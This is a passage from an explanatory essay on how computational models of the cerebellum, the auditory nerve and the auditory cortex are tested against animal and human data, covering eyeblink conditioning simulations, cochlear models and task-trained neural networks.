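The nucleus also inhibits the inferior olive, the source of the climbing fibres. In the simulation, this feedback keeps the climbing fibres at about 1.2 spikes per second, a rate at which the weakening and strengthening of synapses cancel out. Once the blink is well learned, the nucleus inhibits the olive with each blink. If no puff arrives to offset this inhibition, the climbing fibres fire below their usual rate, the weakened synapses recover and the blink disappears. Extinction therefore follows from the same rules as learning.

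### Predictions tested in animals

According to Li and colleagues, the 2000 simulation reproduced many of the behavioural properties of eyelid conditioning, including learning, extinction and the timing of the response, but not all of them. The builders knew about these behaviours when they chose the wiring and the learning rules, so the match is only partly independent of how the simulation was built. Experiments done to test the model's predictions are better evidence.

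One such experiment concerned the early part of the tone. If the cerebellar cortex both produces the blink at the right time and suppresses it at the wrong times, then destroying a little of the cortex should disrupt one function more than the other. Medina, Mauk and colleagues found an unusual pattern of responses in the simulation, and the same pattern in animals after making small electrolytic lesions.

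The simulation also predicted the cause of savings, which is faster relearning after extinction. It has a second site of learning, where mossy fibres connect directly to the nucleus. *Cerebellar mechanisms for motor learning* (Medina, 2000) describes how extinction in the simulation erases the changes at the Purkinje cells but leaves some of those in the nucleus, which then speed up relearning. To test this, experimenters reversibly disconnected the cerebellar cortex in animals at several stages of extinction and relearning. The results confirmed the prediction that some changes remain in the nucleus.

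But the nucleus is not the whole explanation. Jirenhed, Bengtsson and Hesslow (2007), in *Acquisition, extinction, and reacquisition of a cerebellar cortical memory trace*, recorded from single Purkinje cells through the same stages. The cells' learned response disappeared when the stimuli were no longer paired and returned with substantial savings when pairing resumed. Some trace of the learning must therefore survive extinction in the cortex, or in the cells that send it input, regardless of what remains in the nucleus.

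The Texas researchers also tested the account of extinction by infusing drugs into the inferior olive of rabbits. They implanted tubes in 20 animals, but only four tubes were in the right place, so the results come from four rabbits. Picrotoxin, which blocks inhibition, prevented extinction. The rabbits kept blinking through a session of 108 tones without a puff. After an infusion of plain fluid, the same rabbits stopped blinking within such a session.

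NBQX, which blocks excitation, had the opposite effect. The blinks faded even though every tone was still paired with the stimulus. To rule out that the drug was slowly spreading to a place where it disabled the blink, the researchers ran another session that began 40 minutes after the infusion had started. The rabbits blinked normally on the first trials, and their blinking then declined at the same rate as before, so the decline depended on the trials rather than on the time since the infusion started.

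These infusions are strong evidence about what drives extinction but much weaker evidence about the timer. Any model in which the nucleus inhibits the olive and low climbing fibre activity reverses learning would give the same results, whatever its timing mechanism.

### From 12,000 granule cells to a million

The first simulation was so small that each Purkinje cell received only about 1/160 of the granule cell inputs a real one has. Li and colleagues increased the number of granule cells to 1,048,576, raising this to about a third. They ran the model on a graphics processor, which took nine seconds to simulate five seconds of activity. They kept the same plasticity rules and cell types but rescaled the synapses to account for the larger number of inputs.

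The simulations used the summed output of eight nucleus cells as the eyelid's response. The table compares the simulations with rabbits at different delays between the start of the tone and the puff.

| Delay (milliseconds) | 12,000 granule cells | About a million granule cells | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No learning | No learning | No learning |
| 250 | Reliable blinks | Reliable blinks | Learn |
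| 750 | Reliable blinks | Reliable blinks | Learn |
| 1,000 | Weak, unreliable blinks | More reliable blinks | Learn |
| 1,150 | Almost no learning | No learning | Learn |

The larger model also failed at 1,500 milliseconds. If a shortage of granule cells had been the only cause of the earlier failures, a nearly hundredfold increase should have helped more. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may still lack some features of the wiring. The failure at 100 milliseconds, however, is evidence for the model, because rabbits cannot learn that delay either, and a modeller who cared only about producing blinks would have had no reason to build in that limit.

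Li and colleagues then gave the simulation the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, which they had not used in building it. They gave it two output networks, one pushing the cart left and the other right. Mossy fibres signalled the pole's angle, speed and acceleration, and climbing fibres signalled errors.

At first the error signal came only when the pole had tipped too far to recover. The simulation balanced the pole by the third trial, then lost the ability, regained it and lost it again. The extinction mechanism caused these losses. During a successful trial the nucleus inhibited the olive, and no error signal arrived to offset the inhibition, so the model unlearned what it had just learned. The builders changed the error signal so that its probability rose with the pole's angle, and after that the simulation kept the ability.

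The researchers did not alter the simulation's internal settings for pole balancing, so this was a real test on new behaviour. But they tried several ways of encoding the pole's movement and signalling errors, and one encoding, based on signals found in a reflex that steadies the eyes, did not work well. Pole balancing is also a standard exercise that quite different learning programs can solve. The early relapses are more specific to this model and more informative, because they show that the proposed extinction mechanism had consequences its builders hadn't planned.

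### Feedback from Purkinje cells

In *Feedback inhibition underlies new computational functions of cerebellar interneurons*, Halverson, Kim and colleagues (2022) later used the simulation to interpret a newly mapped connection. They began with slices of mouse cerebellum in which light made only the Purkinje cells fire, and looked at molecular layer interneurons, which inhibit Purkinje cells. About 16 per cent of 371 interneurons close to the Purkinje cells were inhibited by them in return, but none of 35 further away were. In each of the ten connected pairs they tested, inhibition ran in only one direction.

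A pause in one Purkinje cell can therefore release an interneuron, which inhibits a different Purkinje cell and helps it to pause too. To find out how this would affect learning, the researchers ran the 12,000-granule-cell simulation with and without the connection. Without it, the average correlation between the interneurons' activity and the blink was close to zero. With it, the interneurons that received feedback had an average correlation of 0.60, while the others stayed near zero.

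They then examined recordings of 814 interneurons from ten rabbits. The correlations could be fitted with two bell curves, centred at 0.43 and −0.05. Two bell curves will fit many lopsided distributions, so the fit alone is modest evidence for two kinds of cell. It is more useful to compare skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. Skewness was 0.84 in the rabbits, 0.65 in the simulation with feedback and 0.43 in the simulation without it. This compares rival models against the same data, which most of the tests of the cortical column did not do.

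The simulation also implied that the interneurons with feedback would become more active during a blink. They did in the rabbits, but the researchers could not see in a living animal which interneurons received feedback, so they picked out 71 likely ones by requiring a correlation with eyelid position of at least 0.43. Cells selected this way are almost bound to fire more when the eye closes, so the result adds little evidence for the simulation.

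The order of events was a better test, because selecting cells by their correlation with the blink does not guarantee which type changes first. If feedback drives these interneurons, the Purkinje cells should slow down before the interneurons speed up. Across 136 pairs recorded together, the Purkinje cell usually changed first. When the researchers moved the simulated learning from the Purkinje cells' synapses to the interneurons' synapses, the two types changed at about the same time, with the interneurons slightly ahead. When they simulated learning at both, too many interneurons changed first to match the recordings. The recordings therefore favoured learning at the Purkinje cells over the two simulated alternatives.

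Feedback also improved the simulation's learning, especially at short and long delays. The longest delay in these runs was 1,000 milliseconds, so they do not show whether feedback would fix the failure at 1,150 milliseconds.

### A timer inside the Purkinje cell

Every version of the Texas simulation places the timer in the network before the Purkinje cell, but Germund Hesslow's group at Lund University has argued that the timer is inside the cell. *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Johansson and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that bypassed the granule cell network. The researchers trained Purkinje cells in ferrets by directly stimulating the parallel fibres instead of playing the tone, and the climbing fibres instead of delivering the puff.

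Parallel fibres are the output of the granule cells, so stimulating them bypasses the loop with the Golgi cells. The steady electrical stimulus contained no pattern that could indicate how much time had passed. The researchers also blocked the inhibitory interneurons with drugs. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time, over intervals of hundreds of milliseconds.

*A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* (Majoral, Zemmar and Vicente, 2020) summarises further experiments that are hard to explain if synapse strengths alone set the timing. After training, a shortened burst of parallel fibre stimulation produced the same pause, with the same timing, as the full stimulus. Changing the stimulation frequency did not shift the pause either. In the equation above, either change would alter gᵢ(t) and should therefore alter the timing.

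Drug experiments suggested that the timed pause depends on mGluR7, a receptor for glutamate, the parallel fibres' transmitter. Blocking mGluR7, which starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, abolished the pause. Blocking the main faster glutamate receptors, which open ion channels, left it intact.

Majoral and colleagues turned this idea into a model without a network. A parallel fibre signal releases calcium from a store inside the cell, and the release then continues regardless of the stimulus. The accumulating calcium serves as the clock. If the climbing fibre signal arrives while calcium is present, an enzyme detects the coincidence and makes the next release larger. A protein called RGS then becomes active earlier on each trial. Once it becomes active just before the climbing fibre signal, it stops further change, and the cell has stored the delay.

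For a delay of 150 milliseconds, the protein's activity anticipated the climbing fibre signal after 11 pairings. After 70 pairings it did so for all the delays tested, up to 1,000 milliseconds. Longer delays took more pairings, as they do in animals. But the result concerns the timing of a protein's activity, which is only indirectly related to the movement of an eyelid. Majoral and colleagues also propose the particular molecules as candidates.

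An earlier single-cell model, by Steuber and Willshaw, failed to match real animals in three ways. It learned delays under 100 milliseconds, which animals cannot. When the delay changed, its pause moved gradually to the new time, whereas in real Purkinje cells the old pause disappears and a new one appears at the new time. It could also produce only one pause, while real cells trained on two delays produce two. Majoral and colleagues avoid the first problem because the enzyme in their model responds weakly to very short delays. For the other two, they suggest that different synapses on one cell could store different times.

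### Where the timing dispute stands

Network modellers have continued to work on timing. *Timing in the cerebellum*, a dissertation based on the million-cell simulation, proposes that inhibition among the Golgi cells helps to keep time. *Synaptic basis of a sub-second representation of time in a neural circuit* (2022) describes a simpler timer than the one in the Texas model. Synapses from mossy fibres to granule cells adapt at different speeds, so a constant input produces responses that fade at different rates. Most granule cells peak within 50 milliseconds of the start of the tone, and some take as long as 700 milliseconds to decay. A Purkinje cell can learn a timed pause from this mixture without granule cells that each peak at a different moment.

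That model draws on an experiment in which animals learned correctly timed blinks when constant stimulation of the mossy fibres replaced the tone. The result shows that the tone pathway does not need to supply the timing. It does not distinguish a network timer from a cell timer, however, because mossy fibre signals pass through both. Only stimulation beyond the granule cells can distinguish them, and the Lund results from such stimulation favour a cell timer.

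A network theorist's best reply is that the Lund experiments show a Purkinje cell can time a response by itself, but don't show that it relies on this ability when an animal hears a tone. An electrode drives many parallel fibres together, which natural activity may never do. The cell might have a timer of its own and still take most of its timing from the granule cells. This is a fair limit on the conclusion, but a theorist who replies this way gives up the claim that accurate timing requires a network, which was the main reason to infer the network timer from behaviour.

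Halverson and colleagues found that Purkinje cells change before interneurons, as the Texas simulation predicts if learning takes place at the Purkinje cells' synapses. A timer inside the Purkinje cell would produce the same order, so their recordings do not show which explanation is right either.

*A Biologically Plausible Spiking Neural Model of Eyeblink Conditioning in the Cerebellum* (2020), which presents another model in which a network of granule and Golgi cells produces the timing, states that it is still unclear how the cerebellum learns precise timing. An experimenter could make progress on this open dispute by training an animal with an ordinary tone, then disrupting the Golgi cells while the granule cells continue to pass the tone on. The blink should shift or break up if the network produces the timing, and should stay at roughly the same time if the Purkinje cell does.

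### Other models that blink on time

Several other models have produced the same behaviour with different parts. In *Stimulus-Dependent State Transition between Synchronized Oscillation and Randomly Repetitive Burst* (2011), granule cells fire in irregular repeated bursts, and the pattern of bursts changes over time. The modellers gave zero strength to every synapse that was active between 50 and 100 milliseconds before the puff. When the puff came at 750 milliseconds, the simulated Purkinje cell stopped firing about 200 milliseconds earlier and resumed at about 910 milliseconds. The same procedure worked for delays of 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. The modellers imposed the outcome of learning by hand, so the result shows that the bursts contain enough information to time the pause, but not that a cerebellum could learn to use it.

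The learning rule can vary as well. Geminiani and colleagues (2024) simulated eyeblink conditioning in a spiking network with plasticity at the synapses onto both the Purkinje cells and the interneurons. Learning was badly impaired only when they switched off plasticity at both sites. Halverson and colleagues had concluded from the order of firing that learning at the interneurons was probably unnecessary. Both models learn to blink, but they differ in where the memory is stored.

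*A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning in continuous time* (2025) departs further from the Texas account. Most cerebellar models treat the climbing fibre signal as a correction, whereas this one learns from reward and punishment by estimating how good each situation is. Its simulated animal can open or close its eyelid over 1,000 milliseconds, and is punished if the lid is more than a tenth open at 500 milliseconds. The model learns to close the lid in time, but it is given the elapsed time and the eyelid's position as inputs. The result is therefore evidence about the learning rule, but doesn't show where the timer is located.

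The timing of the blink proves little by itself. As a null baseline, a program of a few lines, with no simulated neurons, could store the average delay between tone and puff and signal a blink 50 milliseconds before the puff is due. It would match the rabbits at delays of 250, 750 and 1,000 milliseconds, and at 1,150 it would do better than a simulation with a million granule cells.

A match to behaviour shows that a proposed mechanism can produce the behaviour. This is useful to know for the Texas simulation, because a wiring diagram doesn't make it obvious that a loop of granule and Golgi cells could keep time for most of a second. The match doesn't show that the cerebellum uses that loop, since a fading synapse or a store of calcium could also keep time. Features of the behaviour that nobody would want in a machine built to blink are better for distinguishing between mechanisms. A program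 that timed blinks with a stopwatch would not fail at intervals of 100 milliseconds, lose its skill when errors stop or relearn faster after extinction unless someone added each of these features on purpose.

Interventions are even better at telling models apart. *Interaction between Purkinje Cells and Inhibitory Interneurons May Create Adjustable Output Waveforms* (2008) presents a model in which slow calcium signals in Purkinje cells and interneurons together determine when the Purkinje cell pauses. The model simulated the timing of eyeblink conditioning, and nothing in the behaviour counted against it. When the Lund researchers later blocked the interneurons, the Purkinje cells still paused at the right time, which did count against the model.

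## Models of the cochlea and auditory nerve

Models of the cochlea, the coiled organ of hearing in the inner ear, and of the auditory nerve describe how sound signals reach the brain, a step that simulations of eyeblink conditioning skip. They are easier to test than most brain models because a computer can reproduce the input, a sound wave, exactly. Physiologists have also recorded the output, spikes in single nerve fibres, from cats and other animals since the 1960s.

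### From sound wave to spikes

One widely used model grew out of work by Laurel Carney in the early 1990s. Zilany, Bruce and Carney (2014) describe what users call the 2014 version in *Updated parameters and expanded simulation options for a model of the auditory periphery*. Bruce, Erfani and Zilany (2017) describe the 2018 version in *A phenomenological model of the synapse between the inner hair cell and auditory nerve*. Each stage of a phenomenological model imitates what a part of the ear does to the signal without simulating that part's physics.

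The sound first passes through a fixed filter that represents the middle ear, whose small bones transmit some frequencies better than others. It then reaches the cochlea, where it makes a long membrane vibrate. Each place along the membrane responds best to one frequency, called its characteristic frequency, so the model has a separate filter for each place.

In a living ear, outer hair cells amplify the membrane's vibrations through a feedback loop, boosting quiet sounds far more than loud ones. The model produces a similar effect without a feedback loop. According to *Reference-Free Assessment of Speech Intelligibility Using Bispectrum of an Auditory Neurogram*, which uses the model to score speech, a feed-forward path sets the gain and width of each cochlear filter.

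Inner hair cells turn the vibration into a voltage. The model distorts the signal and then smooths it, so the voltage follows each cycle of a low tone but shows only a steady rise for a high one. Spikes therefore lock to the sound wave at low frequencies but not at high ones.

At the synapse, the hair cell releases small packets of transmitter onto a nerve fibre. The response adapts, which means that it is strongest when a sound starts and then declines. In the 2014 version, part of the decline follows two exponential curves, with time constants of 2 and 60 milliseconds. A further stage subtracts a running total of past responses:

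r(t) = max[0, s(t) − I(t)], where I(t) = α ∫ r(t′) / (t − t′ + β) dt′.

Here s is the input, r is the adapted response, and the integral runs from the start of the sound to the present. Recent responses have the most weight, but older ones always keep some. The constant α sets the strength of the adaptation, and β limits the weight of the most recent moment.

Finally, a random process turns the synapse's output into spikes. After each spike the fibre can't fire for 0.75 milliseconds (τ), and then recovers gradually. If the synapse's output is S, the average firing rate is roughly S / (1 + τS), so an output of 1,000 per second gives about 571 spikes per second.

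### Meddis's hair cell

Ray Meddis's model of the hair cell and its synapse represents the chemistry more directly. *Modeling the influence of short term depression in vesicle release* (Moezzi, Iannella and McDonnell, 2014) gives its equations. The hair cell's voltage opens calcium channels, and calcium flows in. The release rate k rises with the cube of the calcium concentration, so doubling the concentration makes release eight times as fast.

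In the original version, transmitter moves between three stores:

dx/dt = r₁(M − x) − kx + r₂z

dy/dt = kx − (r₃ + r₄)y

dz/dt = r₄y − r₂z

The first store, x, holds transmitter ready for release, up to a maximum M. The second, y, is the gap between the two cells, and the third, z, holds transmitter that the hair cell is recycling. The constants r₁ to r₄ are the rates at which transmitter is made, restored from recycling, lost, and taken up for recycling.

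When a sound begins, k rises while the first store is still full, so the hair cell releases a lot of transmitter at once. The store then drains until the cell releases transmitter only as fast as recycling and manufacture replace it. This depletion produces adaptation, so the model needs no separate formula for it. A recording in which the firing rate jumps and then declines is consistent with both models, so it does not by itself favor either.

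### Which data set the parameters

Modellers compare simulated fibres with several kinds of recording. Many of the same recordings were also used in setting the parameters of the Zilany–Bruce–Carney model.

| Measurement | What it describes | Role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | How narrow a range of frequencies excites a fibre | Human filter widths come from listening tests and from sounds the ear emits |
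| Firing rate against sound level | Where firing starts to rise and where it levels off | Calibration of both versions, on cat recordings |
| Adaptation | The decline during a sound and the weaker response to a second one | Calibration of the slow adaptation in the 2018 version |
| Locking to a tone that rises and falls in strength | Whether spikes follow the changes | A check after the 2014 changes |
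| Spontaneous firing | The rate and pattern of spikes in silence | Calibration of the noise and the synapse in the 2018 version |

The 2014 version began as a correction to the 2009 model, in which fibres with characteristic frequencies above about 2,000 hertz (Hz) fired too fast in response to loud tones. These fibres also responded more strongly to a 500 Hz tone than fibres tuned to low frequencies did, which is clearly wrong. Zilany and colleagues halved α, changed another setting, and then plotted the new firing rates against cat recordings. The rates agreed with the recordings, but this is a calibration result because the recordings were the target for the changes. The team also found that five other properties, including the locking in the table, had hardly changed, which is useful to know because repairing one part of a model can easily damage another.

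Bruce and colleagues also acknowledge that they adjusted the structure and parameters of the 2018 version using the same published data that appear in their results.

### Right average rates, wrong spike patterns

Auditory nerve fibres fire even in silence, some more than 50 times a second. The 2014 version reproduced the spread of these spontaneous rates across fibres, mainly by adding slowly drifting noise to the synapse, but it got the pattern of the spikes wrong.

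One measure of the pattern is the Fano factor, which is the variance of spike counts across many windows of equal length, divided by their mean. Completely random spikes give 1, and more regular spikes give less. In a cat fibre that Bruce and colleagues used for comparison, the Fano factor dipped below 1 for windows of about 100 milliseconds and rose well above 1 for longer ones. Shuffling the intervals between spikes made the dip shallower, so the dip depended partly on the order of the intervals. In the 2014 version of the model, the dip occurred at 10 milliseconds and remained after shuffling, and the rise at longer windows was much too large.

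The order of the intervals was also wrong in the 2014 version. Short intervals tended to come together, whereas in most fast-firing fibres a short interval tends to precede a long one.

To fix this, Bruce and colleagues gave each synapse four docking sites, places where it can release a packet. After a release, a site takes about 14 to 16 milliseconds on average to dock a new packet. A short interval between spikes often means two sites are empty, which makes the next interval longer. They also reduced the noise and gave the fibres a range of spontaneous rates to replace the spread the noise had produced. The new version had its dip at 100 milliseconds, and short and long intervals alternated as in the recordings.

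Their formula for the average interval between spikes shows why firing rates had not exposed the fault:

average interval = d/4 + p + 1/S,

where d is the docking time, p is the fibre's own recovery time and S is again the output that drives the synapse. With d at 16 milliseconds, p at 1.2 and S at 100 per second, the interval is 4 + 1.2 + 10 = 15.2 milliseconds, or about 66 spikes per second. A synapse with no docking delay and S at about 71 per second has the same average.

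The recordings of spontaneous firing guided the repair, so the improved match to them is weak evidence for docking sites. Experiments with cochlear implants provide better evidence, because the implants stimulate the nerve electrically and bypass the synapse. The 2014 version placed a slow recovery, with a time constant of 12.5 milliseconds, in the nerve fibre, but researchers found no recovery that slow there in these experiments. The slow recovery therefore probably occurs at the synapse, as the new version assumes. The choice of four sites is less certain, because Bruce and colleagues found in preliminary simulations that any number from three to nine gave similar spike patterns.

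Moezzi and colleagues repaired the Meddis model differently. They made release briefly less likely after each packet, with a time constant of about 2.5 milliseconds, and added noise to the calcium channels. A realistic simulation of channels opening and closing did not produce the right correlations between spikes, but more abstract noise did. Their repaired model also matches the recorded Fano factors qualitatively, with a much shorter delay at the synapse, so even these finer statistics are consistent with more than one mechanism.

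### A prediction tested in gerbils

In *Notched noise reveals differential improvement in the neural representation of the sound envelope*, Heeringa, Klug and colleagues (2025) used the 2018 version of the model to make a prediction, then tested it with recordings from gerbils. The sound was a tone whose strength rose and fell 128 times a second. At moderate and high levels, a fibre tuned to the tone fires almost constantly, so its spikes stop following the rises and falls. In the model, the spikes partly followed them again when noise was added at neighbouring frequencies, probably because the noise reduced the cochlea's amplification.

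The researchers measured locking by vector strength, which is 0 when spike timing is unrelated to the rhythm and 1 when all spikes come at the same point in the cycle. In the model, one kind of noise raised vector strength by 0.23. They then recorded from 24 gerbil fibres, using six kinds of noise. Vector strength rose significantly with two of them, but neither was the kind that had produced the 0.23 rise in the model. The largest rise in any fibre was 0.15.

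Every fibre improved with at least one kind of noise, but each had up to six chances to do so, and most would have improved at least once even if the changes were random. The significant results support the direction of the prediction much more strongly than its size. They also concern the cochlear part of the model, since a different synapse attached to the same cochlea could well have led to the same prediction.

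### Eight models, one set of sounds

*A comparative study of eight human auditory models of monaural processing* (Osses Vecchi, Varnet and colleagues, 2021) compared eight freely available models of single-ear hearing on the same tones, noises and clicks. It compared their signals after the simulated cochlea, hair cell, nerve and midbrain. Researchers had already validated each model against recordings or listening tests.

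Two of the models are biophysical and simulate the cochlea as a chain of sections coupled by fluid. Two others are the 2014 and 2018 versions described above. The remaining four, called effective models, use simpler filters and are designed to predict what people hear. The table gives the average width of the cochlear filters for quiet and very loud noise, as a multiple of a standard estimate for people.

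| Model | Type | Width at 40 decibels | Width at 100 decibels | Seconds to process one second of sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dau 1997 | Effective | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| King 2019 | Effective | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| Relaño-Iborra 2019 | Effective | 0.85 | 1.15 | 7.7 |
| Osses 2021 | Effective | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| Zilany 2014 | Phenomenological | 0.59 | 1.57 | 87 |
| Bruce 2018 | Phenomenological | 0.59 | 1.57 | 163 |
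| Verhulst 2015 | Biophysical | 0.51 | 3.05 | 123 |
| Verhulst 2018 | Biophysical | 0.58 | 2.30 | 320 |

All the models responded most strongly at the start of a tone and then adapted. In all of them, the hair cell also followed the individual cycles of a sound less well at higher frequencies, but the size of this decline varied. Between about 1,100 and 4,000 Hz, the cycle-by-cycle swing in the hair cell's output fell by about 60 per cent in the King model and by more than 92 per cent in five others. In nerve fibres, the steady firing rate levels off for loud sounds, but in most of the effective models it did not.

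The agreement among the eight models is less impressive than it would be if they were independent. The two phenomenological models simulate the cochlea and the hair cell in the same way, and the 2015 Verhulst model uses the same type of equation for its hair cell, so these three agree partly because of their shared design.

The models disagree about loud sounds. At 100 decibels, the widest average filter is more than three times as wide as the narrowest, though every model had passed some earlier validation. They cannot all be right, so the earlier tests must have done little to constrain filter width at that level. Osses Vecchi and colleagues compared the models with one another, not directly with recordings, so the results don't show which models are wrong. They advise users to check which sounds a model's builders tested it on.

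### Adding a listener

A simulated nerve only produces spikes, so researchers add a decision stage to predict a listener's answers in a hearing test, such as "the second tone was higher". The simplest decision stage to interpret is an ideal observer, which calculates the best possible performance on the task given those spikes.

Suppose that a fibre fires 20 spikes on average for one tone and 22 for another, with a standard deviation of 4 in both cases. (The numbers are invented.) The usual measure of how easily an observer can tell the tones apart is

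d′ = difference between the averages / standard deviation,

which here is 2/4, or 0.5. For n independent fibres like this one, d′ grows with the square root of n, so 100 fibres give 5. If the standard deviation were twice as large, they would give only 2.5. A nerve model with the right average rates but the wrong variability will therefore predict the wrong hearing threshold, which is one reason to care about the Fano factor.

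*Human discrimination and modeling of high-frequency complex tones* (Guest and Oxenham, 2022) used this method to study how the nerve carries pitch. Theories differ on whether the brain infers pitch from which fibres fire most or from the timing of their spikes. Listeners compared notes made of several pure tones, either at about 1,500 to 3,000 Hz or at about 8,000 to 14,000 Hz, where spikes probably can't lock to the individual tones. The smallest pitch difference they could hear was about five times as large in the high range.

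Guest and Oxenham found that a second, overlapping note made thresholds 3.7 times worse in the low range but only 1.5 times worse in the high range. They had expected it to do most harm in the high range, by blurring the pattern of which fibres fire. They then gave the output of simulated nerves to an ideal observer. The information in the simulated nerves accounted well for how much pitch discrimination worsens at high frequencies. They make this claim only in relative terms, because an ideal observer, unlike a person, wastes no information.

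The study used three published models of the human auditory nerve to check that the result did not depend on the choice of model. This protects against a peculiarity of one model, but not against a wrong assumption that all three share. Nobody has directly measured the frequency at which phase locking fades in people, and estimates of the highest frequency at which it is useful range from 1,500 Hz to between 8,000 and 12,000 Hz.

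Other researchers simulate a less perfect listener. The Dau model compares each sound with a stored template, and the King model can include random noise and imperfect memory. These features are realistic, but they add free parameters. If the simulated nerve carries too much information, a modeller can hide the error by adding noise to the simulated listener.

The same difficulty affects the evidence for Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory pathway, which continues from the cochlea into the brainstem. Watts founded a company, Audience, that sold noise-reduction chips for mobile phones. The chips are evidence that the approach can separate a voice from noise, but not that the brain does it the same way, because an engineer can use any method that works. Kurzweil described the model's results on listening tests as "very similar" to people's, but readers can't tell from this how large the differences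 were or whether a simpler program would have done as well. Even if the results had matched exactly, the tests covered the whole chain at once, so an error in one simulated region could have cancelled an error in another.

### From cats to people

Researchers cannot normally put electrodes into the auditory nerves of healthy people. *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, which feeds the 2018 version's output to trained networks, notes that researchers have directly compared the model's responses only with recordings from animals. Some of the model's settings, such as the widths of the cochlear filters, use values for humans based on listening tests and on faint sounds the ear gives off.

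Even the filter widths are uncertain. Osses Vecchi and colleagues give two formulas for the sharpness of human tuning, Q, which is the characteristic frequency f divided by the filter's width:

Q = 12.7 × (f/1000)^0.3

Q = f / [24.7 × (4.37 × f/1000 + 1)]

At 4,000 Hz, the first formula gives a Q of about 19, or a filter 208 Hz wide, and the second gives a Q of about 9, or a filter 456 Hz wide. The phenomenological and biophysical models follow the first formula for quiet sounds, and the effective models follow the second. Listening tests helped set the human filter widths, so a later match to similar listening tests would be partly a result of calibration.

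Users don't always match the model's species setting to the species whose nerve recordings support it. Goldsworthy (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Synchrony in the Auditory Nerve*, calls the model "rigorously validated" on physiological recordings and behaviour, then runs the 2014 version with its human setting, although the nerve recordings that support the model came from animals. Ashida (2026), in *Benefits of Enhanced Phase-Locking for Binaural Coding of Amplitude-Modulated Sounds*, makes the safer choice of the cat setting in the 2018 version, because most of the recordings to be explained came from cats.

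Heeringa and colleagues indirectly tested their prediction in people. Listeners can locate a sound by comparing when its rises and falls reach each ear, but only if fibres tuned to the same frequency carry this information in both ears. In the model, fibres tuned to neighbouring frequencies carry a loud tone's rises and falls most clearly, but when noise is added, the fibres tuned to the tone do. Noise in only one ear should therefore cause a mismatch between the ears. As predicted, the seven listeners judged the sounds less well with noise in one ear than with noise in both. This result is weaker support than a recording from a human nerve would be, because noise in one ear might also interfere with locating sounds in other ways.

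## Neural network models of auditory cortex and the prediction of unseen responses

Models of the cochlea and auditory nerve cover hearing only up to the point where signals reach the brain. The auditory cortex, which helps people recognise words and music, is much harder to describe stage by stage. Some researchers therefore train an artificial neural network on a listening task and check whether its internal activity resembles activity in the cortex, mainly by testing whether the network can predict the brain's responses to held-out sounds.

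### From a network's units to a brain response

Most of the human recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. Because the signal is slow, researchers summarize a voxel's response to a two-second sound as a single number.

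They then play the same sounds to the trained network and average the activity of each unit (an artificial neuron) over the length of the sound. For each voxel, they fit a linear map, which is a weighted sum of the units in one layer:

predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Here u is a unit's average activity and w is its weight. The weights are free parameters, and researchers usually calibrate them on about half of the sounds. A layer often has more units than there are sounds, so an unrestricted fit could match the calibration sounds perfectly and still predict badly, as the cubic curve did. To prevent this, researchers use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

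squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights.

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. Researchers choose λ using only the calibration sounds, then fix the weights and predict the voxel's responses to the remaining sounds.

The usual score is variance explained, the square of the correlation between predicted and measured responses. As an invented example, suppose that a voxel's responses to five held-out sounds are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4, and the predictions are 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 0.6, so the variance explained is 0.36, or 36 per cent.

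Some of the remaining 64 per cent may be measurement noise. Suppose the voxel's responses have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that two equally good sets of measurements would correlate at 0.6. Even a perfect model could then explain only 60 per cent of the variance, a limit called the noise ceiling. The network's 36 per cent would be 60 per cent of that ceiling.

Noise in the calibration data also makes the weights less accurate. To correct for this, researchers fit the map to separate scans and check how well the resulting predictions agree. If the predictions have a reliability of 0.9, a raw score of 36 per cent becomes a corrected score of 0.36 / (0.6 × 0.9), or 67 per cent.

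### A network trained on words and music

The best-known study of this kind is by Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*. They trained a network to identify which of 587 words came in the middle of a two-second speech clip, and to assign music clips to one of 41 genres. Most of the training clips had background noise, such as a recording of a city street. The input was a cochleagram, a simple imitation of the cochlea's output that shows how the energy at each frequency changes over time.

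The researchers tried nearly 200 network designs and chose among them by their performance on the tasks, without using brain data. The final network had seven shared layers, followed by separate branches for speech and music.

They first compared the network's behaviour with people's. Eighteen listeners did the word task with several types and levels of background noise. The conditions that were hard for people were also hard for the network, with a squared correlation of 0.92. A simple measure of how much the noise distorted the cochleagram gave only 0.37. The researchers had not fitted anything to the listeners' answers, but as they point out, any system close to the best possible performance might make similar errors. The match was weaker for music, where the squared correlation between people's and the network's genre confusions was 0.25.

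The brain data came from eight people who had heard 165 everyday sounds in a scanner, 113 of them neither speech nor music. Across the auditory cortex, the network explained a median of 69.9 per cent of the variance in their responses after correction for noise. An older model, with a single stage of filters each tuned to a particular pattern of change across frequency and time, explained 55.1 per cent. The older model had at least as many features as any layer of the network, so the network's advantage did not come simply from having more weights to fit.

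As a baseline, Kell and colleagues gave the same network random weights and fitted a new linear map to it. This untrained network still explained a substantial share of the variance, though less than the filter model. Training therefore improved the predictions, but part of the trained network's score did not depend on learning.

The researchers also found that the network's intermediate layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical region to process sound, while its deeper layers best predicted responses in the surrounding areas. This pattern remained when they left out speech and music, and it did not appear in the network with random weights. They took this as evidence that the auditory cortex processes sound in successive stages. The pattern is good evidence that the surrounding areas respond to more complex features of sound, but it doesn't show that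 signals pass from one area to the next, as they do between the network's layers.

The researchers also compared the network with the brain without using the linear map. The network's deeper layers responded less to steady, noise-like sounds than to sounds whose character kept changing. The researchers looked for the same difference in the brain and found it outside the primary auditory cortex but not within it. They had used the network to form a new hypothesis about the cortex, which a good fit alone would not have given them. However, they checked it in recordings they had already used, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

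### Networks that predicted poorly

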